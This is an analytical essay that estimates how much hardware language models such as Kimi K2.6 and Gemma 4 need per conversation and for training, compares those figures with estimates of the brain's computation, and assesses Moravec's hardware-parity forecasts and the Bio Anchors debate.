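Hardware-parity forecasts are about machines, so comparing language models with them also requires knowing how much hardware one conversation takes up. For Kimi K2.6, this ranges from 6 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending mainly on how many people share the machine and how fast they want answers.

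### Prefill and decode

A computer answers a message in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time.

Prefill and decode need roughly the same arithmetic per token but use memory very differently. During prefill, a chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens. When decoding a single conversation, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches. In *What is your GPU*, the Belgian research institute imec recommends keeping in mind how many FLOPs a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory.

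Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, can perform 1,250 floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte and is used for two FLOPs per token. Generating text for one user therefore takes only four FLOPs per byte fetched, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time. A chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory can do well at this kind of work (SemiAnalysis, *Memory bound vs compute bound*).

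A comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes the imbalance to the geometry of flat chips, whose capacity for arithmetic grows with their area while their connections to the outside grow only with the length of their edges. Hardware serving many people at once can share each fetch of the parameters among them, but it has to fetch a separate KV cache for each conversation.

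### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast this rack can run Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In May 2026 it had the highest score of any open model on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, about the same as GPT-5's. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so each token takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOPs. Generating tokens at the pace of speech takes 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/47 of the lowest brain estimate.

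The rack's rated capacity is 7.2 × 10^17 4-bit operations per second, 72 times the highest brain estimate. It has 13.4 terabytes of memory and can move 576 terabytes per second. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so reading the whole model from memory once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

Epoch AI takes a typical request to have 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If every part of the rack worked at its rated speed, the two stages would take these times:

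| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms, however many users there are |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms, plus 0.5 ms per user |

The 868 milliseconds come from fetching all the parameters a thousand times, once for each output token. Fetching takes less time with only a few users, because the rack can skip some experts, but it takes the same time for 100 users as for 800.

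Engineers have found ways to use the chips' idle arithmetic capacity. In chunked prefill, the chips process some users' prompts while they fetch parameters to generate tokens for others, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 870 users. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so one fetch can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of decode, although the computer discards its work on wrong guesses. Kimi K2.6 also compresses its KV cache, which greatly reduces the number of bytes to fetch. The attention step then takes three or four times as much arithmetic, and the extra operations serve only to save memory traffic.

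Real systems fall short of their ratings. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth. With these corrections, the rack writes about 400,000 tokens per second:

7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s ÷ 400,000 tokens per second = 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs of rated capacity per output token

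That is 28 times the 6.4 × 10^10 FLOPs in the token's own forward pass. Reading the prompt explains most of the difference. At 400,000 tokens per second, a request with 1,000 output tokens occupies the rack for 2.5 milliseconds. Reading the prompt takes 1 millisecond at the rated speed and about 1.5 at 65 per cent of it, so roughly 60 per cent of the capacity goes on prefill. Epoch AI's times also allow a division by type of work:

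| Use of the rack's capacity, per output token | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass for the token itself | 6.4 × 10^10 | 4% |
| Forward passes for eight prompt tokens | 5.1 × 10^11 | 28% |
| Attention, in both stages | about 5 × 10^11 | 28% |
| Lost to inefficiency and delays | about 7 × 10^11 | 40% |

The attention figure is the least certain. Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for writing as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in its final formula, and the table uses 0.5. Attention also runs at 8 bits, so each operation uses about twice as much capacity as a 4-bit one.

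### One user's share

A user's share of the machine is the capacity per output token multiplied by that user's speed. The table also includes speeds from SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, measured on the same type of rack, and two cases in which one person uses the hardware alone.

| Arrangement | Tokens per second for each user | Rated FLOP/s for each user | Position against 10^13 to 10^16 |
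|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rack, Epoch AI's estimate, speech pace | 3.3 | 6.0 × 10^12 | below |
| Shared rack, Epoch AI's estimate, thinking pace | 8.4 | 1.5 × 10^13 | inside |
| Shared rack, Epoch AI's estimate | 35 | 6.3 × 10^13 | inside |
| Shared rack, measured | 64 | 6.4 × 10^14 | inside |
| Shared rack, measured | 103 | 6.0 × 10^15 | inside |
| Shared rack, measured | 141 | 1.7 × 10^16 | above |
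| Three chips, one user | – | 3 × 10^16 | above |
| Whole rack, one user | – | 7.2 × 10^17 | above |

The rack could serve about 11,400 people at once at 35 tokens per second, which is roughly the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept. At the pace of speech, it has enough arithmetic capacity for 120,000 people but enough memory for only 46,000, because each conversation's KV cache takes up about 280 million bytes on top of the memory used by the model. With 46,000 conversations in memory, each would take up 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the rack's rated capacity, which is within the range of estimates for the brain. The figure of 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s is realistic only if the rack writes each answer in a quick burst and moves the cache elsewhere while the person reads.

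The measured rows come from throughput per chip, which SemiAnalysis appears to count with prompt tokens included. At 64 tokens per second for each user, each chip processed 8,980 tokens per second. About a ninth of these, or 1,000, would be output, so the whole rack would produce about 72,000 output tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's 400,000. The faster service for each user explains part of this gap. Another likely reason is that Epoch AI extrapolated its figure from experiments substantially smaller than a full rack. SemiAnalysis' own results also vary. Its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with data up to August 2026, gives only 4,594 tokens per second per chip, even at the slower speed of 50 tokens per second for each user.

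Serving a user at 141 tokens per second instead of 64 uses 27 times as much of the hardware's rated capacity, because fewer users share each read of the parameters from memory.

Nvidia's newer rack, the GB300 NVL72, has 50 per cent more rated arithmetic than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth. If arithmetic were the main limit, it should run Kimi K2.6 about 50 per cent faster. SemiAnalysis measured a gain of 11 per cent at 64 tokens per second per user and 5 per cent at 141. In the August ranking, at 50 tokens per second, the gain was 22 per cent. A forecast based on rated FLOP/s would therefore overstate how much more conversation the new rack can handle.

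Longer prompts also increase the share of the hardware each user needs. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 racks in existence at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. The racks have a combined rating of about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so one user at 35 tokens per second would take up 7 × 10^13, 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s respectively. The last two figures are probably too high for programming agents, because Epoch AI treats every prompt as new, whereas an agent's cache usually already holds most of the text.

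All these ratings are for 4-bit operations. Counting each one as a quarter of a 16-bit operation, as DeepSeek does, would divide every figure in the column by four. The fastest shared service would then fall within the brain range, but the whole rack would still be 18 times the top of that range.

One conversation doesn't need a whole rack. Three chips, with about 186 GB of memory each, are enough to hold Kimi K2.6. Together they are rated at 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while the model's parameters require just 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s at thinking pace. The buyer gets the extra arithmetic only because it comes with the memory. The computer would also have to fetch the 16 GB of active parameters 8.4 times per second, or 134 GB per second, which is less than a fiftieth of what one chip can move. A machine with 500 GB of memory that could perform only 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s would take at least 16 minutes to process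 an 8,000-token prompt, compared with 25 minutes for a person reading at 238 words a minute.

### A small model on a gaming card

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is eight times the lowest brain estimate and close to Moravec's 10^14. The card has 24 GB of memory and can move about 10^12 bytes per second.

A dense model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 GB. The card has to fetch all of it for every token:

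10^12 bytes per second ÷ 8 × 10^9 bytes per token = 125 tokens per second

125 tokens per second × 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per token = 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That speed is the most the card can reach in one conversation without techniques such as speculative decoding, and it uses about 2 per cent of the card's arithmetic capacity. Changing the model's size would not raise that share. A model with 16 billion parameters needs twice the FLOPs per token but runs at half the speed, so the card still performs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Because the card performs two FLOPs for every byte it fetches, it would need five times the bandwidth to reach even the lowest brain estimate while writing for one person. At the pace of speech, the 8-billion-parameter model needs only 5.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the card's rated capacity.

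Models that fit on such a card now write well. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*, one of the Gemma 4 models has 26 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 13 GB. It scored 1441 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Gemma 3 27B, Google's earlier dense model, scored 1365. If Arena ratings work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the newer model's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

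Generating text at the pace of speech, this Gemma 4 model performs 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, 1/400 of the lowest brain estimate. But its Arena rating does not compare it with human writers, and compressing its parameters to 4 bits may make its answers slightly worse.

Results from two other Gemma 4 models suggest that even less hardware would be enough for many purposes. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* reports benchmark results for that model close to those of the 26-billion-parameter one, and it runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The second-smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, solved 42.5 per cent of the problems in the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, while Gemma 3 27B solved 20.8 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave E4B a score of 19 on its general index, compared with 6 for the previous version.

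### Is a gaming card enough for human-level AI?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He expected that such an AI would need important new ideas, and his estimate allowed about three years for improving the software after people had learned how to write it.

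For the arithmetic, he used an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, which he considered a very conservative upper limit and which the card nearly matches. For memory, he guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB and that it knew 100 times as much as any person about the subjects it covers. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about 1 GB. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB, and the card could go through all of it 100 times per second. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which if anything seemed to him too much.

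Jacob Cannell objected to using the card's rated speed. Graphics chips reach that speed only when they apply each parameter to many inputs at once. A single mind supplies one input at a time, so the chip would have to fetch about one byte from memory for every operation. At 10^14 operations per second, that would take the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s, or 10^14 bytes per second.

Cannell did not think that compressing the brain's knowledge would solve the problem. He argued that fast circuits are never the most compact ones, so compressing a brain into 10 GB would increase the arithmetic it needs. He gave the example of a very compact neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. The computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point, whereas a large table of points takes far more memory but gives the answer in a few steps.

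Another participant compared how many of Nvidia's H100 chips the brain's computation and memory would each require. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and every connection updated 1,000 times per second. That comes to 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second, which 17 H100s could perform at their peak rating. Storing the connections at one byte each would take 68 trillion bytes, which would fill 850 H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

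Byrnes replied that a program need not store anything for each synapse. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one fact in a thousand different calculations, while a computer can store the fact once. He also argued that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment. Someone may not notice that a painting resembles a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions it, which would not happen if the brain searched its whole memory with every thought. A program that worked like the brain would fetch only a small part of its memory at a time.

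The objection led Byrnes to lower his odds a little before publishing. In 2024 he raised his limit for the brain's stored information to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. Byrnes said this hardly affected his conclusion, but 100 GB would not fit in the card's memory, and the card could read through it only ten times per second.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that either man can settle the matter by converting brain figures into chip figures. According to the paper, a brain has to save energy and space and learn continually from one experience at a time, while a graphics chip has to work on dense blocks of numbers with little bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity. A program designed for the chip might therefore divide the work between memory and calculation quite differently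 from a brain.

Kimi K2.6 is one such program. These are its requirements for one conversation at thinking pace, leaving out the KV cache and the arithmetic for attention:

| Requirement | Amount | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 0.0065 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.34 × 10^11 bytes per second | 0.13 |
| Memory | 500 GB | 21 |

Cannell's warning about arithmetic ratings holds for Kimi K2.6, which needs 21 cards but would use less than a thousandth of their combined FLOP/s. A single card has too little memory to hold the model, though its bandwidth would be sufficient. The model uses only 3 per cent of its parameters for any given token, much as Byrnes supposed that most memories lie dormant, and one card could fetch those fast enough. Byrnes's claim therefore depends heavily on how much a human-level program has to store. One card has enough memory for a program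 as compact as Gemma 4, but only about a twentieth of the memory needed for one with as many parameters as Kimi K2.6.

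## Whether these results confirm or undermine hardware parity

At the pace of human speech or thought, every language model in this table performs fewer operations per second than the lowest estimate for the brain. The figure for GPT-4's size comes from a leak, and the figure for GPT-5's size is an outside estimate.

| Model | FLOP/s at speech pace | FLOP/s at thinking pace | Times below 10^13, thinking pace |
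|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.7 × 10^12 | 6.8 × 10^12 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^12 | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 | 2 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.3 × 10^11 | 8.2 × 10^11 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 1.1 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.5 × 10^10 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 160 |

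Other ways of counting give higher figures. GPT-5 performs about 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPs for each second of a programmer's work it replaces, and one user's share of a rack running Kimi K2.6 can exceed the highest estimates for the brain. These figures have different implications for each of the three claims of hardware parity.

### Is the brain figure enough?

The sufficiency claim is that a computer matching the brain's estimated operations per second could do what a brain does, given the right software. That includes holding a conversation, which the models in the table do with fewer operations per second. This result counts in the claim's favour, because finding that fluent English takes 10^18 FLOP/s would have been strong evidence against it.

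These results give little support to any particular estimate of the brain's operations per second, however. If Moravec had mistakenly set the limit at 10^20 instead of 10^14, the results would fit it just as well, because they fall far below both figures.

GPT-5's work on software is a harder test because its compute totals are closer to the brain estimates. GPT-5 performs 5 × 10^13 to 2.8 × 10^15 FLOPs for each second a human would spend on the same work. This range includes a rough allowance for the text GPT-5 reads and assumes that a cache supplies 95 per cent of that text. A machine running GPT-5 at 10^13 FLOP/s would be slower than a human programmer. At 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, it would keep up over most of the range.

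Someone who believes 10^13 operations per second is enough can answer that GPT-5 is wasteful and that better software would keep up at that speed. They could say the same about any program that is too slow or not clever enough, so the claim is very hard to refute. Language models have made the idea that brain-level computing power is sufficient somewhat more believable than it was in 1998, but nobody will be able to confirm it for the whole of human ability until a machine with that much computing power has that ability.

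### Could a machine manage with less?

These results count more strongly against the claim that hardware parity is necessary. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) described four future generations of robots and gave each the computing power of an animal. He predicted that a robot with 100,000 MIPS would be "mouselike", able to improve at its chores through reward and punishment, and that the ability to abstract and generalize would come only in the fourth generation, with 100 million MIPS. At the pace of speech, V4.1-Flash performs 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or about 110,000 MIPS if one FLOP counts as one instruction. That is roughly the power of Moravec's mouselike robot, yet the model completes 74 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering test.

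Someone who believes hardware parity is necessary can reply that language uses only a small part of the brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, V4.1-Flash matches about 1/9,400 of it. Using Moravec's figure of 1,500 grams for a human brain, that fraction would weigh 0.16 grams, compared with the 0.1 grams he gives for a goldfish's whole brain. It would weigh 1.6 grams if the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, and about 16 grams at 10^13. Brain scans show language regions in both the frontal and temporal lobes, and programming presumably uses other regions too. The reply is therefore believable if the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, doubtful at 10^14 and very hard to accept at 10^15.

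Moravec's writing suggests a better reply, that brains may be inefficient at language. He pointed out that people use tens of billions of neurons to do arithmetic at about one digit per second. If an engineer rewired the same neurons as arithmetic circuits, they would compute a million times faster than the early computers. A pocket calculator doesn't show that the estimates for the brain are wrong, because evolution never shaped the brain for long division. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while speech is much more recent, and writing and algebra are more recent still. If the brain handles these newer skills inefficiently, a machine could match people at them with very little computation and still need something like the brain's full power to catch a ball.

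This may well be true, but it greatly narrows the necessity claim. DeepSeek's models solve competition problems in mathematics and programming that most people could not, though V4.1-Flash trails the strongest closed models on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though the sizes of the best models are secret. If all this work resembles long division, much of what people mean by human-level AI does not require as many operations per second as the brain performs.

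It also conflicts with how Moravec ranked human skills in 1998. He imagined them as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic and memorizing in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction" on the highest peaks. Llama 3.1 405B passed for human in five minutes of typed small talk, using less computation than the lowest brain estimate. Such conversation is only part of social interaction, but Moravec did not expect machines to manage it while they still struggled with housework.

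Robots still lag behind people at everyday physical tasks, and the low counts for language don't indicate how much computation those tasks need. But it isn't clear that a shortage of operations per second explains the lag. Moravec thought that robots with 5,000 MIPS might be able to do almost any simple chore by about 2010. High-end personal computers had reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000 and were doubling in power about every year, so 5,000 was only a few years off. No robot that could do those chores was on sale in 2010. Moravec may have greatly underestimated the computation needed, or the obstacle may be software, training data or the robots' bodies.

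Taken strictly, the claim that no program can match the brain with fewer operations is false for conversation and for much written intellectual work, unless the brain performs only about 10^13 operations per second and these activities use very little of that. The evidence against the claim is weaker for long software tasks, because GPT-5 may use more operations for an hour of work than a brain running at 10^13 per second. The claim is untested for bodily skills.

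### Moravec's dates and prices

Moravec several times revised his forecast of when computers would match the brain. He recounted the early versions in 2004. His two forecasts from 1988 come from a passage of his book *Mind Children*, which Paul Christiano quotes in the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). That essay, by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacks such forecasts.

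| Year of forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 machine | 2020s |

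The first two forecasts assumed that somebody would pay for AI on the scale of the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and nobody did. The supercomputer forecast from 1988 came true early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. (Yudkowsky's essay puts the date at 2008.) The forecast for personal computers came true more than a decade early, in 2017, when Nvidia began selling the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card that performs about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

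In his most commonly quoted forecast, from 1998, Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) before 2030. He reasoned that machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 money), performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Its successor, the RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999 and performs about 10^14. The buyer also needs a computer to put the card in, so the total price is somewhat over his target, but this is still very close for a forecast made more than two decades ahead. Computing power doubled about every 16 months between a good personal computer in 2000, at 1,000 MIPS, and the RTX 4090.

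A strict judge could object that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on large blocks of similar arithmetic. Moravec himself distinguished specialized from general-purpose speed, rating the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general purposes. The card's memory is also much too small. At the one megabyte per MIPS that Moravec considered normal, the RTX 4090 would have 83 million megabytes, about 3,500 times the 24,000 it has.

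Moravec was less accurate about how AI would arrive. He argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Programs that read printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared when those computers passed 100 MIPS. He thought supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to imitate a human mind by about 2008, but that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate a mind when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

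GPT-3 appeared in 2020, two years before the RTX 4090, because a company was willing to use very expensive machines to make it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen reads Moravec as treating cheap computing power only as a precondition, after which the research could properly begin. On that reading, language models came earlier than Moravec's view implies.

Moravec noted in 1998 that machines could already recognize speech and translate, but he gave no separate date for conversation. At the rate of progress he saw, machines would match humans at even the hardest tasks within another half century, or by about 2048. Only then would they be able to talk as intelligently as any human on any subject. His book *Mind Children* points to an earlier date, 2028, in a section called "Human equivalence in 40 years".

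The timing claim was fairly accurate about hardware, and GPT-3 and its successors arrived at about the time the hardware became affordable. But the models people talked to ran mostly in data centres, and their developers did not have to wait for a $1,000 machine to match the brain. It is therefore doubtful that cheap hardware determined when the models arrived.

### Training compute as the limit

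According to Moravec, the biggest supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few million MIPS (a few times 10^12 operations per second), and the latest of them could have a trillion bytes of memory. V4-Flash needs 8.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s to generate text at the pace of speech, and its parameters take up less than 284 billion bytes, so one of those supercomputers could probably have run it.

Nobody could have trained V4-Flash in 1998. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per active parameter per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. A computer performing 3 × 10^12 operations per second would have needed more than 25,000 years. This suggests that a lack of computing power for training language models held the field back much longer than a lack of power for running them. Researchers also did not invent the transformer, the type of network that these models use, until 2017, and 32 trillion tokens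 of digital text would have been hard to find in 1998.

If training is the limit, the brain figure should be multiplied by the time a person spends learning. A billion seconds is about 32 years, which gives:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, a third of that, and Llama 3.1 405B's took about 4 × 10^25. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on as much text as V4-Flash, its training took 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion FLOPs, or about 10^25. The table converts these totals into human lifetimes of 32 years.

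| Model | Training FLOPs | Lifetimes at 10^13 | Lifetimes at 10^15 | Lifetimes at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 10^25 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 40 | 4 |

These ratios are much closer to what we would expect under hardware parity. At Carlsmith's figure, a model trained with about a third of a lifetime's computation could write news articles but failed at much else, and models trained with several lifetimes' worth can solve hard mathematics problems. The closeness could still easily be a coincidence, since the estimates for the brain put a lifetime's computation anywhere from 10^22 to 10^25 operations.

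A single lifetime may also be the wrong unit. The comment *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* points out that almost anyone can learn to recognize objects in photographs, but for many other skills a society has to train many people to get one who is very good. If one person in a hundred could become as good an artist as an image generator, the human total for that skill would be a hundred lifetimes, or 10^26 operations at Carlsmith's figure. A lifetime's operations also leave out the structure that evolution gave the brain at the start. However, a person learns from far less text than a model does and spends most of those 32 years on things other than writing.

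Longer training can pay for itself quickly by making a smaller model good enough. V4-Flash took about 2.2 × 10^24 more FLOPs to train than GPT-3, and each token it writes takes 3.2 × 10^11 fewer. The saving repays the extra training after about 7 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was producing 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, so at that volume it would take about nine hours. (Not all of the saving comes from longer training, since V4-Flash also has a better design.)

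A brain serves only one person, so the computation it uses to learn can't be spread across many users, as a language model's training can. This difference partly explains the low counts in the first table.

Moravec anticipated much of this. He predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, would learn from big collections of examples, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot, letting the robots "do more with less". A thousand times his estimate for the brain is 10^17 operations per second. A computer that fast could train GPT-3 in 36 days, but it would need about three years for V4-Pro and nearly 13 for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers went on to build much more powerful computers for training than he predicted.

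### Did the brain comparison help forecasters?

In his comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with the alternatives, and that forecasts based on biology had done relatively well by that standard. The alternatives were often poor. Moravec recalled that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field only lacked some theoretical breakthroughs. In 1998 many experienced researchers thought fully intelligent machines were a few centuries away. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control.

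Forecasts based on brain comparisons can also be roughly right despite large errors in the comparison, because computing power grows so fast. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec say that a mistake of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by only about ten years. A roughly correct date therefore does little to confirm the estimate behind it.

Yudkowsky objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of AGI depends on three things, and Moravec could measure only one of them, the growth of computing power. The growth of knowledge about how to build AI is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows how much computing power AI would require at a given level of knowledge. The hardware needed falls as knowledge grows and the hardware available rises, so the two must meet at some point, but we can't work out when from the number of operations a brain uses.

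Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting from energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. Anyone who has scaled up a language model would say the analogy goes too far, because more training computation improves these models fairly regularly, while supplying a computer with more watts does not.

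Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers can still keep improving algorithms, and asked whether chatbots like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

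Chess experiments that Christiano commissioned support both views. Winning the 1995 computer chess championship would have taken about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, and less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old software, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. Software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not have done so on any realistic amount of hardware. Language looks like the second case, since a supercomputer from 1998 could probably have run V4-Flash.

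Yudkowsky also predicted with great confidence that people who knew what they were doing could build a mind as powerful as a human one using fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He was right about language, though his reasons don't explain the result very well. One was that chips can perform billions of steps in sequence each second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. But GPT-3 passes each token through only 96 layers, which is not far from the 100 or so sequential steps that neuroscientists estimate the brain has time for in a quick act of perception. Another was that transistors are more precise than synapses, yet V4-Flash works well with only four bits per parameter.

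The best-known later forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, often called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly from the brain's operations per second, and when developers could afford it. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

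Alexander (2026) concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of Cotra's method held up. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, an estimate based mostly on one study of image recognition. They improved by about 200 per cent a year. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance at issue, would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. When a reviewer put the newer numbers into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

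This can be read as a success for Cotra, with one wrong input, or for Yudkowsky, who had said nobody could forecast that input, the growth of knowledge. Alexander leans towards the first reading. He notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but credits Yudkowsky with being right that 2050 was too late. He also concedes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors, one of which counted the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history, cancelled out, and that this may have been luck.

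It is also debatable whether there has been a new paradigm. Since 2024, language models have improved partly by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, which Cotra's forecasting model did not include. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. But it matters for comparisons with the brain, because it moves computation from training to use.

*Open Thread 422* (2026) passes on a problem closer to the brain comparison itself, found by David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's essay. Cotra guessed that AI programs use computation about 300 times less efficiently than a brain, give or take a factor of ten, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI programs of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years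 earlier or later. Over those decades the software changed enormously. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, GPT-3, which already existed when Cotra wrote, used about a ninetieth as many operations as a tenth of a brain, and V4.1-Flash uses about a thousandth as many.
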